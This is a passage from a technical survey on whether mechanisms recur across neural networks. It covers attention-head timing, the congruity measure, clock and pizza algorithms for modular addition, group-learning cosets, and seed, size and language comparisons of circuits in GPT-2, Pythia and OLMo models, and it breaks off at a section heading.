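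Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the head's attention weight from token $i$ to token $i-1$. A score of 0.8 means the head puts 80 per cent of its attention on the previous token.

The highest score in each model rose around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variance across all sizes and seeds. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 when the models differed only in seed and 0.95 when they differed in size.

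The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, attention to the previous token showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers. Development also began earlier in larger models, with a steeper rise and a higher peak.

The correlations probably make the agreement in timing look closer than it is, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. The onset is more informative, and the fitted curve puts it between steps 512 and 2,000. Larger models may have higher peaks partly because the maximum is taken over more heads.

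Trott acknowledges that the experiment measured only where heads attend. It therefore did not test the functional axis, and the timing of when heads appear can't replace that test. Trott cites evidence that several specialised circuits begin to form between about 2 and 10 billion tokens, so two heads that appear at the same point could still have different functions.

### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

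A researcher has to know what to look for in each model to compare two models on any of these axes. Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without first describing the algorithm.

They define an interpretation as a high-level causal model that abstracts one of the network's circuits, with an output that differs from the circuit's by no more than a chosen error. An implementation of that interpretation is any way of setting the network's internal functions for which this remains true. One circuit can fit several interpretations, and one interpretation can fit many circuits, so Sun and Toneva compare whole sets of implementations. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the sets for two interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$, the distance between the interpretations is

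$$d(A_1, A_2) = \max\Big(\sup_{F \in I_1}\inf_{G \in I_2} d(F, G),\ \sup_{G \in I_2}\inf_{F \in I_1} d(F, G)\Big)$$

where $d(F, G)$ measures how much the internal values of two implementations differ on the task. The formula finds the implementation in either set that is furthest from everything in the other. Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if this distance is below some threshold $\varepsilon$. A few implementations in common are not enough, because one remote implementation makes the distance large.

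Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate equivalence by the following steps:

1. In each model, find components that don't matter for the task, and alter them. This produces variants that should still use the same algorithm.
2. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second. Measure how well a linear map can turn the activations of one into those of another.
3. Record whether the first model's two variants are closer to each other than to the second model's.
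4. Do the same with the models' roles exchanged, and repeat with new variants.

If the models share an algorithm, a variant should be no closer to its own relatives than to the other model. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons in which its own relative is closer. The resulting score, called congruity, is

$$1 - |2p - 1|$$

Congruity is 1 when $p$ is one half, 0.2 when the relative is closer nine times in ten, and 0 when the relative is always closer.

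Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each, with between two and six layers. Four of the algorithms sort the list and then check it in different ways, and the other two look for duplicates without sorting. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between those and the other two, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

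Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier circuit studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. They conclude that someone could study Pythia-160M to learn how Pythia-2.8B does this task. They couldn't explain why two of the Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than the other Pythia models did.

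The sorting experiment is the more convincing of the two because its variants differed widely in architecture and weights. The variants of GPT-2 and Pythia differed only in what certain unused heads contributed, which covers a small part of the possible implementations. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data, so a linear map between them might fit poorly even if both used the same algorithm. High congruity is therefore better evidence that two models share an algorithm than low congruity is that they don't.

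A third experiment compared next-token prediction with part-of-speech labelling in GPT-2. The process for predicting closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation was more congruent with labelling than the average for next-token prediction, which was 0.48. This fits the idea that predicting these tokens and labelling parts of speech both depend on grammar, but the score doesn't identify which steps they share.

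### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks trained on modular addition are a hard case for all these criteria, because researchers still disagree about how many algorithms they have found even though they can try every input and examine every weight. Modular addition gives the remainder when a sum is divided by some number $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, $10 + 3 = 1$.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on this task and described what others later named the clock algorithm:

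1. Place each number on a circle, so that $a$ becomes $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. Here $w = 2\pi k/p$, and the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ wind around it.
2. Add the two angles, which gives $(\cos w(a+b), \sin w(a+b))$. This requires multiplying the coordinates of $a$ by those of $b$.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the logit

$$Q_{clock} = \cos w(a + b - c)$$

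which is highest when $c$ is the correct answer.

The networks used several circles with different frequencies and added up the logits.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then trained a similar transformer with constant attention, so that it always weighted the two numbers equally. Attention could no longer do the multiplication in step 2. They proposed that this network uses another method, the pizza algorithm:

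1. Place each number on a circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. The result is

$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

3. Double the angle. An MLP layer can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.
4. Give each possible answer the logit

$$Q_{pizza} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos w(a + b - c)$$

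On a 12-hour clock, 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 240 degrees, which is 8. The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between them, which lies in the direction of 120 degrees, and doubles that angle to also get 240.

The extra factor in the pizza formula gives the algorithm a characteristic weakness when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then at the centre and has no direction. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. A second circle with a different frequency can help, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

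Zhong and colleagues compared two networks trained with $p = 59$. In the network with constant attention, the logit of the correct answer depended strongly on $a - b$. When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99.2 per cent of the variance in this network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75.5 per cent. The network's accuracy with one circle was 32.8 per cent, falling to zero at particular values of $a - b$. In the network with ordinary attention, accuracy with one circle did not depend on $a - b$.

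"The Clock and the Pizza" reports results for transformers trained with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks changed from pizza-like to clock-like, and wider networks changed at a higher share. Some networks may use one method on some circles and the other on the rest.

These networks seem to use two algorithms, judging by their outputs, but the evidence for the intermediate steps is less complete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by listing the MLP layer's output for every input, which shows what the layer computes but not how.

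### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are both versions of a more abstract algorithm they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem shows how to find a number from its remainders. Suppose we want a number between 0 and 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

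Each of these lists is a coset, which here means a set of numbers with the same remainder. The numbers from 0 to 58 can't be split this way because 59 is prime, so McCracken and colleagues use approximate cosets, groups of numbers that lie close together on a given circle. On the circle with frequency 17, the numbers appear in the order 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, because $17 \times 7 = 119$, which is one more than twice 59. The neighbours of 20 on this circle are 13 and 27. A neuron with this frequency can indicate that the answer is near 20 on the circle, and neurons with other frequencies rule out 13 and 27.

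This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for a modulus $n$ (59 in the experiments above), a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. The number of frequencies in trained clock, pizza and MLP networks did grow roughly as $\log n$. McCracken and colleagues could also replace neurons with fitted sine waves and keep full accuracy under many training conditions, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, networks learned the frequencies that produce those cosets more often than others.

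The prediction doesn't hold for networks that solve the task with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings. These networks use every possible frequency, about $n/2$ of them. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number so much.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim, which is that the clock does not arise in ordinary training at all. They start from the finding that the input to a neuron in the first MLP layer is close to

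$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R)$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are constants for that neuron. If the two constants are equal in every neuron with a given frequency, the neurons together encode only the sum of the two points on the circle. These sums fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the constants are unrelated, the neurons encode both points separately, and the possible values form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two points turns the torus into the disc. In neither case do the neurons receive the circle of summed angles that step 2 of the clock algorithm requires.

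They tested this on hundreds of newly trained networks and on a clock and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both published networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance among first-layer neurons with the same frequency, and the points formed a disc. In the newly trained networks, neurons responded most strongly to nearly the same pairs of numbers whether attention was ordinary or constant, with statistically reliable but very small differences. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding or mixing them first, learned the torus.

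These results are good evidence against step 2 of the clock algorithm. They do less to explain why the two networks in Zhong and colleagues' study produced different outputs, since networks can start from the same disc and use it differently in later steps. The two kinds of network therefore seem to have the same first-layer representation, but whether they have the same algorithm depends on how much of the later computation the description includes.

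### Networks that learn other groups

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a suitable rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another is the set of all ways to rearrange five items, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Researchers have had a similar dispute about networks trained on such groups.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for every finite group. It assigns each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ such that

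$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$$

so a network can combine two elements by multiplying their matrices. The clock is the case in which the matrices are rotations. They found this algorithm consistently in networks with different architectures, trained on various groups, and used ablations to check it. But which circuits a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. They therefore call the evidence for universality mixed. The networks agreed on the family of circuits but not on the members.

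*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) describes networks trained on rearrangements of five items and gives a different explanation. One coset, for example, is the set of all rearrangements that put item 4 in second place. Some neurons' inputs were nearly constant within each coset of a particular kind. Such a neuron is best understood as firing when a certain item is not in a certain place, and enough of these exclusions leave only one answer.

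According to McCracken and colleagues, this finding refutes the claim that all such networks multiply matrices. They conjecture instead that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and they rely on the earlier coset study for rearrangements, so the conjecture is untested for the many other groups. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) also sought a unified account of these networks that they could verify.

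An intervention can help distinguish the two explanations. If a neuron responds only to cosets, replacing one rearrangement with another from the same coset should barely change the neuron's value. Matrix multiplication doesn't require this. However, both explanations could be true at different levels of detail, if a network uses coset neurons to get the effect of multiplying matrices.

### Is the sameness bought by vagueness?

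A sceptic could object that clocks and pizzas look alike only because the description they share is so general. Any two networks that solve the same task share some description if it is vague enough. For example, "it outputs the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $p$" is true of a clock, a pizza and a network that has memorised all 3,481 sums for $p = 59$.

Sun and Toneva prove a version of this objection. If researchers may choose any level of description, any two models with the same outputs on a task count as equivalent, because both can be described by a causal model with only an input and an output. One can also build a third network that runs both models side by side and averages their outputs, and each original model is an abstraction of it. So the claim that two models share a mechanism means little until researchers specify which intermediate quantities the description must include.

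A fixed level of description can still be very vague, so the description must also predict the results of interventions, or the errors a network makes, in ways that rival descriptions do not. The idea that a network combines evidence from several circles passes this test. Suppose we delete every circle except the one with frequency 17. By the clock formula, the correct answer gets a score of 1, an answer that is off by 7 gets 0.994, and an answer that is off by 1 gets −0.24. If the right answer is 20, the network should therefore sometimes answer 13 or 27, and hardly ever 21. We would have no reason to expect this pattern from a memorised table.

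The pizza formula multiplies all these scores by a factor that depends on $a - b$. The factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal and about 0.03 when they differ by 26 or 33. The pizza account therefore predicts the same kind of wrong answers as the clock account, but it also predicts which pairs will produce most of them.

| Description | Predicted errors with only the frequency-17 circle left |
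|---|---|
| Outputs the remainder of $a + b$ | No prediction |
| Combines evidence from several circles | Wrong answers are mostly off by 7 |
| Clock | Mostly off by 7, whatever the difference between $a$ and $b$ |
| Pizza | Mostly off by 7, and most common when $a$ and $b$ differ by 26 or 33 |

The two models share a mechanism at the level of combining circles, and this description is informative because it implies a prediction that could fail. At a finer level, their mechanisms differ to the extent that their errors depend differently on $a - b$, as they did in Zhong and colleagues' two networks.

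The circle description also doesn't fit every network that solves the task. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had clearly circular embeddings by a strict measure. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove their result only under certain conditions on how a network embeds the numbers, so these other networks would be a good test of how general the shared algorithm is.

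Fixing the level of comparison matters just as much when nobody writes the algorithm down. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the level at which congruity compares two models depends entirely on which interventions produce the variants. A researcher who alters only a few unused heads holds most of the implementation fixed and may find that two models differ, while one who allows much larger changes that preserve the outputs could find the same two models equivalent. A congruity score is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the changes the researcher allowed.

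## Evidence on recurrence across training runs, sizes and model families

Language models can differ in random seed, size, training data or architecture. Changing only the seed is the mildest test of whether a mechanism recurs. A mechanism that doesn't recur across seeds is unlikely to recur across architectures, so agreement between seeds is a rough upper bound on agreement between models that differ in other ways. Results also depend on what researchers count as the same mechanism. They have matched neurons, attention patterns, the roles of attention heads and whole algorithms, and they generally report more agreement on roles and algorithms than on individual components.

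### Neurons and attention heads across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The best of many thousands of candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

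$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{i,j} - \max_j \tilde{\rho}^{\,m}_{i,j}\Big)$$

Here $\rho^m_{i,j}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\tilde{\rho}$ is the same quantity after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of model $m$. The researchers called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3 per cent, met this criterion. The figure was similar for Pythia-160M and about 4 per cent for GPT-2 small, a difference that surprised the researchers.

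Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, to medical text or to a token's position, and one makes the model less likely to predict a year. Others affect later components in recognisable ways, for example by making an attention head attend to the first token, which in effect switches the head off.

These low percentages apply to neurons, and the share of recurring features could be much higher. If superposition spreads a feature over many neurons, two models can both represent it without any matching neurons.

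Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, made a similar comparison of attention heads. They trained small transformers in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for each configuration of two, four or eight layers and five for each version of GPT-2 small. Attention weights are easy to compare across models because they always refer to the same tokens. The stability of head $h$ in model $m$ is

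$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\max_{h'}\ \bar{s}(h, h')$$

where $N$ is the number of models, $h'$ ranges over the heads in the same layer of model $n$, and $\bar{s}$ is the cosine similarity of the two attention patterns, averaged over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had a larger dip in the middle. Allowing a head's match to come from any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most matches came from a similar depth.

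The high scores in early and late layers may be partly an artefact, because Bali and colleagues also found that heads in those layers resemble their neighbours in the same model. If every head in a layer attends mostly to the first token, any of them will closely match a head in another model, regardless of how it differs from the rest of its layer. The scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so the middle layers' score of 0.70 depends on prompt length.

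Weight decay pulls a model's weights towards zero during training. Replacing the Adam training procedure with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the other updates, made heads in the deeper models considerably more alike across seeds but hardly changed how well the models predicted text. How closely two models match internally therefore depends partly on training choices that can have little effect on their performance.

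### Seeds that lead to different abilities

Models that differ only in seed can also behave differently. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained new Pythia models to bring the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers varied more. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, two models would give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time on questions with four equally popular options.

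Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers, which would make the early agreement weak evidence of shared ability.

In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, the loss spiked and accuracy dropped. The statistics of their weights had diverged from those of the other runs long before this happened. Someone who had studied only one of these two models would have had little reason to think it unusual.

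In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show that models trained from different seeds can split into distinct performance groups. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, one group did well and another did badly, with few models in between. The split remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so it was not just a result of marking answers right or wrong. The share of successful seeds rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could easily see a sudden jump.

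Success on the training task doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a general method. One-layer models added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly but never generalised to longer ones. Models that give the same answers when adding 35-digit numbers but different answers with 40-digit numbers probably compute them differently, though Zhao and colleagues did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

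They also made 80 copies of a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave each a new random final attention layer and output matrix, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some copies scored near zero on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because they never learned the answer format. Others scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. All copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about 25 per cent or higher. These results are weaker evidence about separate training runs because the copies shared most of their pretraining.

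### Different heads, same algorithm

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four tasks, including indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement, they used EAP-IG at each checkpoint to find a small circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

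Individual heads often changed roles. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The same model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that role late in training as a head in the last layer took it over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady through these changes.

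To find out whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the trained model identifies indirect objects, then tested three steps of that process at earlier checkpoints. They scored each step by dividing the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could act at that point. For example, if removing the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and removing all input to the name movers lowers it by 2, the score is 60 per cent.

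This test covered models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Once the circuit had formed, the scores were fairly steady and generally above 50 per cent. They were above 70 per cent for the last step, in which name movers make the right name more likely and copy-suppression heads make the repeated one less likely. The heads are selected anew at each checkpoint, so the test can detect the same algorithm in different heads. But a score of 50 per cent means that other components account for half of the effect, and these might work differently.

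The circuits differed in some details across model sizes. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, unlike those of the larger models. Larger models also had bigger circuits, which generally changed less during training.

Most models acquired the tasks after a similar number of tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. The two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, learned indirect object identification at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter one. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) also reports that heads that may help determine the meaning of ambiguous words appeared on similar schedules in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. But Trott found that previous-token heads appear earlier in larger models.

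All this evidence comes from one model family, whose members share training data and most of their design. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can do, and expect harder tasks might allow more varied solutions.

### English and Chinese models

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with CPM-distilled, which has the same architecture and number of parameters but was trained on Chinese. They translated the indirect object prompts into Chinese and used path patching to find a circuit in each model. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.5 per cent of the time, and CPM-distilled did so 84.5 per cent of the time.

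The two circuits are very similar. Both models detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. But only GPT-2 has negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. The Chinese model instead has a copy-suppression head, which takes information directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name.

This is good evidence that the main steps don't depend on shared training text. But it covers only one task and one pair of models, and Zhang and colleagues looked for roles that earlier work on GPT-2 had already defined.

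### One task in three one-billion-parameter models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports much less agreement. Xu compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on four tasks. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs and so uses about a billion of its seven billion parameters per token. OLMo and OLMoE have similar training data, while Pythia's is different.

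For each task, Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with an average, and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers. The table gives the changes for indirect object identification, in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
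| Induction pattern | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Attend to the repeated name (S-inhibition) | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Attend to the other name (name movers) | +7 | −17 | −18 |

A different kind of head mattered most in each model. The 82-point loss in Pythia is unlikely to be due to general damage, because removing the same previous-token heads did not affect its accuracy on another task, completing a date range with a later year. On that task, removing five heads that attend to the starting year lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, about 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. The removal still reduced OLMo's preference for later years, an effect that could not be seen from accuracy alone.

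Xu argues that the method for finding circuits carries over between models, but that the circuits themselves do not. The evidence has several weaknesses:

- **Seeds.** Xu tested one training run of each model, so differences between seeds could account for some of the differences between families.
- **Variable binding.** Xu claims that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same main kind of head with a similar effect. But previous-token heads mattered most for variable binding in both OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points).
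- **The GPT-2 result.** Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues and the original study both found more than 99 per cent on very similar prompts.

The result for Pythia's name movers also seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who found that such heads were important in Pythia models of several sizes. The difference may come from how each study selected the heads. Tigges and colleagues selected heads that performed their expected function and whose removal hurt performance on the task. Xu selected name movers by attention alone, which could also include heads that attend to the right name but lower its score, and removing those would improve performance.

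Two models with the same algorithm can also give different ablation results. If they have backup heads at different steps, removing a given kind of head will harm only one of them. Xu found some redundancy in Pythia. Removing its name movers raised accuracy by 7 points and removing its S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33, but removing both lowered it by 53 and made the model prefer the wrong name on average. Xu's results are therefore better evidence that a kind of head varies in importance between models than that the models use different algorithms.

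### Successor heads, retrieval heads and Mamba

Gould and colleagues identified successor heads in several models, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M. These heads are recognisable by their weights, which turn a representation of "Monday" into one that promotes "Tuesday". Xu instead searched for successor heads by selecting heads that attend to the current item. The strongest candidates in OLMo and OLMoE put at least 95 per cent of their attention on that item. The top candidate in Pythia put 91 per cent on the previous token and 7 per cent on the current one.

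Removing five candidate successor heads lowered OLMo's score on a sequence-continuation task by 81 points, but removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 58 on average. This is the model's first layer, where many heads do essential early processing. Xu did not test whether the selected heads turn one item into the next, so the results are not strong evidence against successor heads as a recurring type.

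Retrieval heads copy a relevant detail from a long text. Wenhao Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that these heads appeared in every long-context model they examined and made up a small share of each model's heads. This is evidence that the function recurs across models, but the heads may find the detail in different ways.

Researchers have also compared transformers with Mamba, which has no attention heads and carries information forward in a state that it updates at each token. Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most of the sparse autoencoder features they compared were similar in a Mamba model and a transformer. They also found that Mamba's induction circuit has a similar structure to the transformer's, except that it stores information about a token one position later. The two circuits can't be compared head by head, but a description in terms of matching and copying can apply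 to both.

### Similar behaviour and similar representations

Similar behaviour across models is easier to find than similar mechanisms. Michaelov and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,400 language model checkpoints, including several seeds each of a transformer and two architectures that update a state, Mamba and RWKV. They found that the models went through similar phases of behaviour in training, despite differences in architecture, data and size.

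Models could easily show such regularity without sharing a mechanism. For example, two models might both begin by predicting common words and later learn which words tend to follow which. This order is useful because of the statistics of the text, but either model could store those statistics in its MLP layers, its attention heads or both.

Similar representations are somewhat stronger evidence because they concern the models' internals. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes at points throughout the models' training for seven language tasks, including parts of speech and sentiment. The changes in probe accuracy correlated at 0.99 between model sizes. This suggests that models of different sizes acquire linguistic information on a similar schedule, although the correlation may overstate the agreement, as with Trott's curves.

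Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim in 2024, the platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model is trained on text and another on images. The supporting evidence comes from measuring whether two models represent the same items as similar.

Measures of this kind can mislead, as Bali and colleagues point out about centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another. They still used CKA to compare residual streams across seeds, and found that residual streams were more stable than attention heads. But they measured the heads by a different method, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

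Even a perfect measure of similarity would not show that two models share a mechanism, because it compares the results of computations, and different computations can produce the same result. Two models can also use the same representation differently, as the "clock" and "pizza" networks for modular addition seem to do.

Models with a high similarity score can also differ in important details. For example, whether the subject is singular or plural might account for only 1 per cent of the variation in a model's activations. Removing that information would hardly change the model's similarity to another model, but it could reverse the choice between "is" and "are". To show that the two models share a mechanism, researchers would need to change that information in both models and check that the verb changes in each.

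### The main comparisons

| Study | What varied | What had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Seed | Activations of single neurons | About 1 to 4 per cent of neurons matched |
| Bali and colleagues | Seed, within 26 configurations | Attention patterns in the same layer | About 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth, in one eight-layer model |
| Van der Wal and colleagues | Seed and size | Answers and probe results | Kappa of about 0.5 between seeds, but similar probe results over training |
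| Zhao and colleagues | Seed and size | Performance beyond the training task | Seeds split into successes and failures |
| Tigges and colleagues | Training time and size | Roles of heads and steps of an algorithm | Heads changed, while the main steps stayed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training data and language | Roles of heads in a circuit | Same main steps, with some different heads |
| Xu | Model family | Which attention pattern matters most | Usually different |

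Studies find the most agreement across models when they match steps of an algorithm, and the least when they match single components or the importance of one kind of head. This is consistent with the case for describing mechanisms at a higher level than individual components, but no study in the table applies all the criteria to the same models, so part of the pattern could come from the choice of tasks.

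### Why models might agree

Tigges and colleagues suggest that shared training data may explain the similar timing. All the Pythia models in their study were trained on the same text, so each kind of pattern appeared equally often for every model, and one theory holds that models learn skills in order of how often they are useful. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is the most direct test of this explanation, because GPT-2 and the Chinese model had different training data. The two models still developed the same main steps for indirect objects.

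That comparison keeps the architecture fixed, which might itself favour the same solution. For example, a transformer can only copy an earlier name by using attention heads. The Mamba results suggest that architecture is not the whole explanation for induction. But it may still have some influence, since Xu found that different heads mattered in OLMo and OLMoE, which have similar data but different architectures. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models rely especially on previous-token heads, which mattered most in OLMoE on three of the four tasks. This is still only a hypothesis, because it is based on one model of this type and one training run.

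To separate the effects of data, architecture and chance, researchers would need to train several seeds of each architecture on each of at least two datasets. The models that Michaelov and colleagues used include several seeds of three architectures, so they might be a good starting point for finding shared mechanisms.

To identify the indirect object in these prompts, a model has to distinguish the repeated name from the other one, so any successful model probably has a step that depends on repetition. Finding this step in different models is therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than finding a similarity in something the task leaves open, such as whether the model directly lowers the repeated name's score. GPT-2 and the Chinese model differed in details of this kind.

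Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that a task's demands shape the mechanism. Unlike Chinese verbs, English verbs change form in the past tense. When the multilingual model Qwen2-0.5B had to produce a verb it had already seen in another tense, one head that copies the verb was active in both languages. Another head, which promotes past-tense forms, was frequently active only in English.

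In another multilingual model, BLOOM-560M, the heads active on indirect objects in English were more similar to those active on indirect objects in Chinese (a correlation of 0.72) than to those active on past tense in English (0.48). These comparisons show that the model reuses heads according to the task, but because both are within one model, they don't show that a separately trained model would do the same.

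However, the demands of a task can't explain everything. Every model in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment had the same task, but only some learned to add longer numbers. AdamW also made heads more alike with the task, data and architecture unchanged.

Finally, some of the agreement may come from how researchers choose mechanisms to compare. They usually begin with one already found in a small model, on a simple task, with a recognisable attention pattern, and such mechanisms may be unusually likely to recur. Indirect object identification appears in three of the studies in the table largely because the circuit in GPT-2 small is well known. Researchers also take the head roles they look for in other models from that circuit, so a different solution may be harder to notice.

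Gurnee et al. and Bali et al. avoided this problem by comparing every neuron or head, not just the interpretable ones, and found less agreement. But they also used a stricter criterion, matching individual components, so either difference could explain the lower figures. A fairer test would be to choose behaviours at random from one model, find a mid-level account of each, and use interventions to look for the same intermediate quantities in other models. The share that recurred would be a much better guide to how often a typical mechanism recurs than the record of induction heads and name movers.

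## What a partial explanation can and cannot support

Every account of a language model described so far leaves something out. Whether the gap matters depends on what is missing and what the account is used for.

### Three kinds of gap

An account that covers only some inputs supports predictions about similar inputs, but extending it further is risky. Wu and colleagues tested their account of Alpaca only on a limited range of prices, and it could be wrong outside that range. The positional account of binding worked for stories with two characters but failed for lists of twenty.

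An account may also explain only part of an effect. The indirect object circuit's average logit difference is 0.46 lower than GPT-2 small's. The circuit still accounts for most of the difference, but on a prompt where the model only slightly prefers the right name, a contribution of 0.46 could determine the answer.

An account that reproduces a high share of an effect can also omit components that cancel each other out. Suppose a model's logit difference is 4, and the account leaves out one head that adds 2 and another that subtracts 2. The account still reproduces the full difference, although each missing head has an effect half that size. GPT-2's negative name movers show that heads with opposite effects do occur together. Editing only one of the missing heads will produce a result that the account doesn't predict.

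Finally, an account may leave out details of the implementation, as descriptions of mid-level mechanisms do on purpose. Feng and Steinhardt's binding account, for example, describes the labels but not the heads that use them. This omission doesn't harm predictions of what happens when an experimenter swaps two labels, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to remove the model's binding ability by editing weights.

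A single percentage can't express all three gaps. It can't separate the first two, as the adding network showed, and it doesn't measure how much of the implementation is known.

### Does more detail make a better explanation?

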